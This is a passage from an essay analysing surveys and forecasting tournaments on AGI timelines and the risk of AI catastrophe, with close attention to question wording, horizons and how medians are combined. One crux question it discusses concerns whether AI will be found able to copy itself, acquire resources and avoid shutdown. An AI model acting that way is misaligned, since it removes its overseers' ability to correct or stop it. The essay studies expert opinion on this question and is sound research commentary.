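Earlier surveys also asked the same people for both a date and a risk, but mostly reported them separately. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) describes Alexander Kruel's interviews with 37 experts in 2011 and 2012. Conjecture (2023), an AI safety company, surveyed its own staff. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey by the AI Digest, which recruited respondents through X and a newsletter.

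| Survey | People | Date | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, 2011–12 | 37, of whom 20 gave full dates | median 2035 for roughly human-level AI | many of the published answers near zero for extinction, given "badly done" AI |
| Conjecture, April 2023 | 23 | most answers 2030 or 2035 for AGI | median 80% for extinction or severe disempowerment by AI, no horizon |
| AI Digest, 2025 | 421 | half expected HLMI by 2030 | three-quarters gave over 10% to extremely bad outcomes from HLMI |
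| Summit, February 2026 | 59 | median 2033 for AGI | median 25% for extinction or disempowerment before 2100, any cause |

Conjecture's staff and the Summit's attendees gave similar dates, but their median risk estimates were 55 percentage points apart. The missing time limit probably explains little of this gap, since Conjecture suspected that its staff had roughly this century in mind. The comparison can't show why the estimates differ, because the staff were a small group from one company and answered nearly three years earlier. But it does show that a reader who inferred one group's risk estimate from its dates could be badly wrong.

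The AI Digest survey paired dates with forecasts of AI progress during 2025, which are easier to check. People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The group expecting it later was slightly more accurate, but Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be due to chance. One year of benchmark results therefore did little to show whose timeline was better.

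In an October 2022 survey, 42 people, mostly readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave a date for the invention of AI and a probability of catastrophe if it is invented. The second answer is an estimate of c. Thirty-seven of them allowed the release of their raw answers, so a reader can look up each person's date and c together. The mean risk was 42%, but only eleven of the 37 considered themselves even marginally expert.

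A 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk didn't ask for dates, but its individual answers and comments contain information that the medians leave out. Respondents estimated the chance of a drastically worse future from too little technical safety research, and from AI systems that don't do what their users intend. The medians were 20% and 30%. One person answered 20% and 50%, and explained that the gap came from the importance of work on how AI is deployed, which the first question seemed to leave out.

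Economists have published individual forecasts for much longer. The Philadelphia Fed's *Individual Forecasts* contains answers to its Survey of Professional Forecasters since 1968, with an identification number for each forecaster. An AI survey could do the same, although in a group as small as the Summit's, colleagues might recognise someone from an unusual pair of answers.

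## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its follow-up: horizon and answer scale

In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute gave people more time to answer, rewarded accuracy and had them argue with people who disagreed, which most of the surveys described so far did not do. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast the dangers to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. About half were superforecasters and half were experts on one or more of the dangers. The institute's post on the AI results lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the two totals are probably swapped.

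Over four stages, participants made forecasts, debated them with teammates and revised them. Each team summarised its arguments in writing, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations. The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so it used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Under this method, participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and those who came closest scored highest.

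### Two groups and three dates

The institute asked about catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, in which AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives each group's median probability for both.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
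| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio is 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030, so the groups look much closer together on the most distant date. The superforecasters also place a larger share of this century's extinction risk after 2050 (more than 90%, compared with a little over 60% for the experts).

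The choice of event also affects how the risks compare. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice their estimate for AI, but a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, only a fifth of their estimate for AI. Despite the superforecasters' low estimates for AI, both groups gave it the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the dangers.

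Opinions also varied within each group. The fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted other forecasters' answers, had a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24%. These results would favour the lower estimates if people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at predicting the distant future, which nobody has established. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may have already known their colleagues' opinions.

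### What a difference in timelines can explain

The superforecasters also expected advanced AI later than the experts did. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports a median date of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. The superforecasters' 90% interval ran from 2035 to 2120. Both groups were forecasting when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions expertly in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and quickly learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

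A separate question used a looser test for AGI: whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, would affirm that it exists. Superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The five AI experts who answered gave 46% and 87%.

Dividing each group's extinction risk by its probability of AGI by 2100 gives a rough value for c in the earlier formula, R(T) = F(T) × c. It is about 0.5% for the superforecasters and 3.4% for the experts. If the superforecasters adopted the experts' timeline but kept their own c, their risk by 2100 would rise only from 0.38% to 0.44%. Even if they were certain that AGI would arrive this century, it would rise to just 0.51%. The timeline makes more difference to risk by 2050. Adopting the experts' timeline would more than double the superforecasters' figure for that date, from 0.03% to 0.07%, compared with the experts' own 1.1%.

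The short formula leaves out the delay between AGI and a catastrophe, and timelines would matter more if that delay were decades long. Still, most of the disagreement seems to be about what AGI would do.

After the tournament, the institute tried to measure this directly by asking participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. In the tournament, the same respondents had given medians of 0.225% and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute concluded that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate when they assume AGI.

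But the later question didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction. In the tournament, the medians for extinction by 2100 from any cause were also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. The increase may therefore come from counting other causes, and the assumption about AGI may have had little effect. The tournament's expert median includes forecasts from specialists in other fields, so the match could also be a coincidence. A question about "extinction caused by AI, assuming AGI by 2070" would have avoided the problem.

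Moving the deadline for extinction from 2100 to 2200 reduced the ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' medians more than having both groups assume AGI by 2070 did. The experts' median was nine times the superforecasters' without that assumption and six times with it. When the institute asked about extinction by 2200, the medians were 7% for experts and 3% for superforecasters, a ratio of just over two.

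### Eight weeks of argument

Neither group persuaded the other much during the tournament. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for AI risk, while others thought the experts talked too much to people who agreed with them. The institute tested both ideas in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people, half sceptical about an AI catastrophe and half concerned. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the result.

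The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The organisers recruited 11 concerned participants whom they expected to put it above 10%, with help from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community. Because the organisers selected people who disagreed, the size of the initial disagreement doesn't show how divided forecasters are in general.

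Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a forum and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. They forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

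The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited how governments and the public had responded to AI after the release of GPT-4. Both sides could summarise their opponents' arguments well, so Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main cause of the disagreement.

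AGI timelines could not have been the cause either, at least as surveys usually define AGI. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, and concerned participants gave an 88% chance. With those probabilities, c is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group.

The two groups gave very different dates for a more demanding milestone, the year in which AI displaces humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never". Sceptics expected that some important tasks would still require people long after AI had mastered the other 95%, and that physical abilities would lag behind cognitive ones. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared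 with the concerned group's 4%. Researchers who asked only about the first milestone would have missed the disagreement about the second.

### Changing the event and the horizon

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes and about the next thousand years. The outcomes had to be caused by AI or its misuse, and they included extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and a fall in human well-being below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The organisers measured well-being by the average score in the median country, which had recently been Bolivia at about 5.7.

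| AI-related event and period | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Over 60% of people killed within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| Any outcome in the wider set, by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any outcome in the wider set, 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any outcome in the wider set, 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any outcome in the wider set, next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

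The groups differ by a factor of about 170 in the first row and 1.3 in the last. Both the event and the horizon changed between those rows. Widening the event while keeping the 2100 deadline reduced the factor to less than five, and extending the horizon then reduced it to 1.3. Nobody asked about existential catastrophe over a thousand years, so we can't tell how much the longer horizon alone would have narrowed the original gap.

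In percentage points, however, the gap grew from 20 to 27 when the question covered the wider event, because the concerned group's estimate rose by more points than the sceptics'. It then shrank to 10 points at the longer horizon. Anyone who says that two groups "disagree less" therefore has to specify whether they mean the ratio or the difference.

The similar totals also combine different fears. In the wider set, the sceptics' largest single worry for the period to 2100 was that people would use AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state. They gave this a median of 4%, twice the concerned group's figure. Their medians for the three kinds of extinction added up to 0.06%. The concerned group gave 12% to AI intentionally causing extinction and 3% to AI causing it by accident. A policy that prevented AI from killing everyone would therefore remove much of the danger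 the concerned group saw this century, but almost none of the danger the sceptics saw.

A single deadline of 2100 hides how each group spread the risk over time. The sceptics considered a bad outcome more likely in the next century than in this one, so their 7.6%, read alone, makes them look more optimistic about AI than they were. The concerned group saw much more danger before 2100 than after it, perhaps because they thought that people who got through the first decades of powerful AI would probably have learned to control it.

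The sceptics' thousand-year total is also less certain than the table suggests. The 30% is 100% minus their median of 70% for avoiding every bad outcome, but their medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%. Separate medians need not add up, and measuring how much of the difference comes from this would require the individual forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues published each participant's estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100, before and after the project, but only group figures for the longer horizons.

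Nobody alive today will be able to check forecasts for the year 3023, either. Most evidence on forecasting skill comes from political questions that look ahead two years or less, and several participants called their own long-term numbers highly speculative. The thousand-year answers are more useful as a description of each group's outlook than as predictions.

### The search for questions that would change minds

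The main purpose of the project was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions, almost all with answers due by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think of the risk by 2100 if it happened. Their estimate for the case in which it didn't happen then follows from the rule

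P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C),

where U is existential catastrophe by 2100 and C is the event in question. In an example from the report, someone puts the overall risk at 20%, gives C a 35% chance, and would raise the risk to 28% if C happened. That person must lower the risk to 15.7% if it doesn't. The organisers ranked questions by how much the answer would change a person's estimate on average, and by how much it would reduce the disagreement between two people.

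The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table shows the answers of one sceptic and one concerned participant for whom the question had a typical effect on disagreement.

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
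| Risk if it happens | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.20% | 19.4% |

Such a finding would widen the gap between these two participants from about 23 percentage points to 30. If there were no such finding by 2030, the gap would shrink to 19 points, because the concerned participant would worry less. On average, with each case weighted by its probability, learning the answer would reduce the disagreement by only about one percentage point, or 5%. The sceptics as a group would react more strongly to the finding, with their median rising from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance.

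Low estimates limit how much any question can help. By the same rule, a person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising it to 1% or higher. One sceptic discovered this during a call. They had guessed that events in the next seven years were about 50% likely to change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They then realised that their current forecast must be too low and raised it tenfold.

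The answers to other questions would move the groups further apart. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own risk estimates by 2030, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, but the typical sceptic would not change their estimate. Sceptics would learn most if superforecasters became more worried. Each group trusted people who reasoned as it did, so the same news could persuade only one of them.

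Some answers would move members of the same group in opposite directions. One question was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. If it did, ten of the 22 participants would raise their risk estimate, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. One concerned participant thought such growth would show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, and would put the risk at 60%. Another noted that the question excluded output from AI outside human control, so they would take the growth as proof that people had learned to control AI and put the risk at 1%.

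People also found it hard to predict how they would react. One question asked about two separate incidents by 2030 in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. The concerned group's median risk if this happened was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% when the same people spent about an hour on a more detailed version. The incidents raised their estimate of the risk in the first case and lowered it in the second. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there is little evidence that anyone can make such conditional forecasts accurately.

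### Percentages and "1 in X"

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 US college graduates without special forecasting experience. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, close to the experts' 6% and well above the superforecasters' 1%. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of rare events and asked them to state the chance of extinction as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. The median answer was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than the earlier 5% (1 in 20). No wording change in the AI Impacts surveys had nearly as large an effect.

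One explanation is a framing effect. Most people have probably never estimated the chance of human extinction, so they may build an answer from cues in the question. The examples could have suggested that extinction belongs with very rare events, and adding zeros to X is easy. In that case, neither answer reflects a belief respondents held before the survey.

The other explanation is that people report small probabilities poorly when asked for percentages. People rarely use decimals when they talk about percentages, so someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may write 1% or 5% to mean "almost no chance". If so, the "1 in X" format let people express what they already believed, and the 5% was mostly an error caused by the scale.

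The public's second answer, 1 in 15 million, is hard to accept as a considered estimate, though. It covers every cause of extinction, including nuclear war and AI, yet it is about 650 times lower than the 0.0043% chance (about 1 in 23,000) that superforecasters gave to extinction by 2100 from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and volcanoes. The percentage scale may well have pushed answers up, but the new format and its examples seem to have pushed them too far down.

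The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the results can't show which had the larger effect. A better test would randomly assign people to one format or the other, with or without the examples. Researchers could also ask people whether extinction is more or less likely than events of known frequency, which doesn't require them to produce a number.

The result is most worrying for surveys of people who seldom work with small probabilities. AI Impacts' respondents also gave a median of 5% on most of its questions about catastrophe, and some of them may have used that figure to mean "unlikely". The public's answers don't show how much a different format would change those of AI researchers, who use probabilities in their work. The superforecasters could use the low end of the percentage scale, since they put extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million.

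People experienced with small numbers still make mistakes with them. One sceptic in the 2023 project corrected a typing error, saying they had entered one in ten million when they meant one in a million, but the published table gives the original forecast as 0.0000001%, which is one in a billion. Another kept changing the number of zeros in their forecast, the last time "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Medians protect a group's result from such slips, but the slips could greatly change a mean of log-odds or a comparison of two individuals.

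### The first forecasts to come due

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability the groups gave to the outcomes on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

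| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal performance by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The median superforecaster expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. The experts did better on all four questions, but all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that was likely to miss every one.

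Unlike with AI, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, and experts did so by more than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts had also expected machines to remove almost twice as much carbon dioxide from the air as superforecasters had, and both estimates were far too high. Because experts tended to expect faster progress, they were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

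The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either a simple rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended existing trends. Group medians were much more accurate than individuals but didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

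The institute had hoped to learn whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the correlation between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk was close to zero. This is weak evidence either way, because the accuracy score covered forecasts about hydrogen prices and carbon capture as well as AI, so a participant could score well overall despite misjudging AI badly.

Forecasters can also underestimate benchmark scores without underestimating danger, because faster progress is mainly a reason to expect AGI sooner. In the earlier calculation, certainty about AGI by 2100 raised the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk only to 0.51%. Certainty about AGI by 2050 would raise their estimate for that date from 0.03% to about 0.15%, a fivefold increase but still far below the experts' 1.1%. Their estimate would rise further if they thought an early arrival would leave too little time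 to prepare, but the tournament didn't collect forecasts of how c depends on AGI's arrival date.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. If he does affirm it, that will be strong evidence against the superforecasters' timeline, but it won't show which group was right about the danger.

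## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: a misreported scenario question and a two-part AGI question

The tournament collected its forecasts in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys a standing group about once a month, so it can show how their opinions change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, or waves. These drew answers from 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

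Each wave has five or six questions, and panellists explain their answers in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. The institute pays everyone for taking part and also awards prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations.

People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of the experts who answered but 14% of those invited. Staff of leading AI companies were underrepresented, at 8% of those who answered and 18% of those invited. The institute reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results barely changed. Weighting can't correct for people declining because of their opinions about AI, unless those opinions correlate with a trait the institute measured.

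On many questions, forecasters give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, so the institute can separate each person's uncertainty from the disagreement between people. The variance of the pooled forecasts is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert's forecast was 18%, and the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7% to 35%. Individual uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variance. Across all questions of this kind, the split was almost even, so a range of medians like the one from the Summit on Existential Security would have shown only about half of the variation.

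### Three scenarios for 2030

In the first wave, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The descriptions concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts if a system that has it is about as reliable as a suitable professional and costs no more than that professional's pay for the same time.

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews like a good PhD student but rarely finds new, workable solutions to difficult problems. It can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and can book a family holiday. It writes respectable short stories, but its novels need heavy rewriting. In some modern homes, robots make coffee and load the dishwasher, but they are slower than most people and occasionally need help.

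In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer on its own. The moderate scenario lies between the two.

The institute then asked the experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. Their average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. But in the November 2025 version of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of a world closest to the rapid scenario.

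### Why a vote share is not a probability

Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 50% chance that 60% of the panel will choose "rapid" and a 50% chance that 20% will. The expected share is 40%, but "rapid" has a 50% chance of winning a majority. Another panellist might be certain that exactly 40% will choose "rapid". Both would answer 40%, although the second gives "rapid" no chance of a majority.

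With an average share of 23%, the average expert could have given a "rapid" majority any probability from zero to 46%. A higher probability would push the expected share above 23% even if the share were zero in all other futures.

The panel's verdict may also be wrong. If p is the probability of rapid progress, a is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b is the share that would choose it anyway if it didn't, then

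expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

The Effective Altruism Forum user titotal used similar arithmetic in a December 2025 analysis of the question. In an example adapted from that analysis, a panellist might give rapid progress a 23% chance. They might also expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it if progress is slower. This panellist should answer 36%. The next table works backwards from an answer of 23%.

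| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid (a) | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't (b) | Probability of rapid progress (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

A panellist can give the same number for the share and the probability only if they expect the verdict to be unanimous and correct, or if the two kinds of error they expect happen to cancel out.

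The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it, and few people would work out how in the middle of a survey. The institute uses squared error, which rewards people for giving the mean of the shares they consider possible. Absolute error would reward the median, so the panellist in the example should then say 20% instead of 36%. One critic imagined someone who gives a 51% chance to an unmistakable technological singularity (a runaway acceleration of progress) before the end of 2030, and otherwise expects AI to make no meaningful progress. That person should answer 51% under squared error but 100% under absolute error.

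Murphy and colleagues confused three quantities, as titotal showed. They asked panellists for a share of votes, but a footnote described the answers as the probability that the panel would choose each scenario, and the main text reported them as the probability of the scenario itself. Panellists probably made the same mistake. The scenario descriptions filled more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. If some panellists answered with a probability and others with a share, the average of their answers measures neither.

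The same report contains another 23% figure with a different meaning. Murphy and colleagues write that 23% of experts expect AI to "saturate" FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. This is the share of experts whose median forecast was a score of at least 90%. If every expert had given a score that high a 40% chance, the share would have been zero.

### The defence and the correction

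The institute wanted a question it could score. People may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, added that he trusts the panel more than any single member. He imagined a panellist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob to predict his colleagues' answers still produces useful information, and the institute can reward him if he is right.

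titotal replied that one question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of his colleagues. A person who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may think rapid progress is 50% likely and the panel reliable. Someone else may give the same answer because they think the panel will choose at random. A commenter offered a further argument for the design, which is that people sometimes answer more honestly when asked about others' opinions than about their own. That would be a good reason to ask about the panel as well, but the answer would still need the same interpretation.

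Karger also argued that the mistake had little effect on the report, because each of its five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this, but pointed out that only a handful of the 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general, and that the institute had cited this one twice in its announcement.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the report and the announcement. The corrected text says that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress most closely matches the rapid scenario. This wording describes the question accurately, but readers can't tell from it how many panellists answered a different question.

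For future surveys, titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then asking what share of the panel would recognise that scenario if it happened. This would give readers the probability they wanted, and the institute could still combine each panellist's answers into an expected vote share and score that in 2030.

None of this is necessary for a clearly defined event. In the second wave, the institute asked experts for the probability that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The median expert said 60%, a quarter of experts said more than 81%, and another quarter said less than 30%.

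### Was the slow scenario too fast?

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the vote-share problem, also objected that the slow scenario was far too ambitious to be the lowest option, and gave its capabilities less than a 0.1% chance of existing by the end of 2030. Bouchard's main example was the scenario's household robots. The median Metaculus forecast for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032, although that question has some extra requirements, and an optimistic Morgan Stanley analyst expected one around 2035. If even the slowest scenario describes a lot of progress, people may revise their idea of what is normal and give higher answers than they otherwise would.

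One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to pick the best match, so "slow" also covers futures with less progress than the text describes. He agreed that the report should have said so. Some panellists had complained of the opposite problem, that the slow scenario had already arrived. Murphy and colleagues seem closer to that view, since they summarised the scenario as a plateau with "few improvements in capabilities relative to today".

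The reply explains how to classify a future with very little progress, but it doesn't rule out an effect on people's answers. It also leaves unclear how much of the 28% reflects progress as described and how much reflects something slower. The institute could test both points by giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario in which AI barely improves.

Bouchard's outside comparisons all concerned household robots, which are only one part of the slow scenario. Progress in software or writing is weak evidence of whether a machine can load a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen. A scenario that combines many capabilities can be too slow on some and too fast on others, and a single vote on the best match doesn't show which.

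### Whether AGI arrives, and when

In Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about AGI in two parts. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then forecast the year this would happen, assuming that it does.

AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The institute's summary is not quite consistent, because a footnote describes the milestone as beating "top human performance", a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

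A panel vote again decides the outcome, but this time the institute asked for the probability that a majority would agree, so the answers are probabilities. They still concern agreement rather than AGI itself. The panel might take years to recognise AGI, or might announce it too early.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of a majority before 2100. If it happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The heading above these results gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" without the condition, which appears only in the text below.

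Someone who is 80% sure that an event will happen, and 50% sure that it will happen by 2050 if it happens at all, gives it a 40% chance of happening by 2050.

| Date | Probability, if it happens before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.50 ÷ 0.80, or 62.5%. This is halfway between the 50% and 75% quantiles, which fall in 2050 and 2065, so the date must lie between those years. If the probability rises in a straight line between them, the date is about 2057. It may be slightly earlier, because the conditional probability takes 11 years to rise from 25% to 50% and 15 years to rise from 50% to 75%, which suggests that the curve is already flattening.

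The seven-year difference matters when comparing surveys. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task by 2047. If the panel's date is read as 2050, the panel seems to expect AGI three years later than those researchers did, but if it is read as 2057, the gap is ten years. The definitions also differ, and the panel's is easier to meet because it excludes physical work.

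The two-part form is most useful when opinion changes about when AGI will arrive but not about whether it will. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and 74.8% by 2100. In Wave 8, the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance of a panel majority before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2047, which implies a little over 40% by 2050. In four years, the chance by 2100 has hardly changed while the chance by 2050 has roughly doubled, although the two questions have different judges and the two groups of superforecasters were not the same.

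Superforecasters also gave an earlier date than experts did for when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability on METR's test of long software tasks. They expected this by 2028, while the median expert expected it by 2030 and the public by 2037. In the first three waves, superforecasters had expected slightly less progress overall than the experts.

### Why the medians may not combine

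The figure of 2057 comes from multiplying medians, but the expert who gives the median answer to one question may not give the median answer to another. An example with three hypothetical panellists shows how far off the product can be.

| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Y | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Z | 100% | 90% | 90% |
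| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The medians in the first two columns match the panel's. Multiplying them gives a 40% chance by 2050, but the median of the panellists' own overall chances is 20%, and none of the three gives a chance near 40%. Y has no median year before 2100. The 2057 date is therefore an estimate of what the headline date should have been, not a forecast that any particular expert made.

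The Forecasting Research Institute could remove the doubt by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median. It did something similar in Wave 9, in May and June 2026, when panellists estimated the risk of a global catastrophe from AI and from any cause. The institute divided each person's estimate for AI by their estimate for any cause, then took the median. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk this century to AI if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, and about 30% if it progresses slowly.

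Wave 9 also had another two-part question. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Assuming such an event happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. The institute accurately headed the result "more likely than not by 2050", which matches the overall forecast. Heading it "by 2035" would have repeated the problem with the AGI question, because the overall chance by that year is about 31%.

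Disputes over the institute's headlines extend beyond its AGI forecasts. Good Judgment, the company that supplies the panel's superforecasters, complained about the summary of Wave 5, which covered AI's results on a forecasting benchmark. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) rejected the word "bullish" and argued that the full report gave a very different account. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in how superforecasters compare with AI, but readers can check its complaint because the institute publishes full reports as well as summaries.

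### Asking the same people again

Wave 8 asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, repeating a question from the first wave nine months earlier. Panellists spread their probability over a ten-level scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

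These small averages hide larger individual changes in both directions. About 15% of participants moved up by more than one level from their first answer, and 11% moved down by more than one level. Two surveys of different people could have shown the rise in the average, but not that so many individuals had become less impressed by AI's prospects. Because the same people answered both times, a change in who took part can't explain the rise.

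The share of these experts who gave level 8 the highest probability rose from 38% to 53%, a more visible change than the one in the mean. But this share is a poor measure of how far opinion has moved, because an expert who was undecided between levels 7 and 8 needs only a slight change of mind to switch.

### Scenarios as conditions

The institute has since used slow and rapid progress by 2030 as conditions for other forecasts. The median expert in Wave 9 put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. The figures were 1% and 5% for 2050, and 0.08% and 1% for 2030. The institute summarised this as a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

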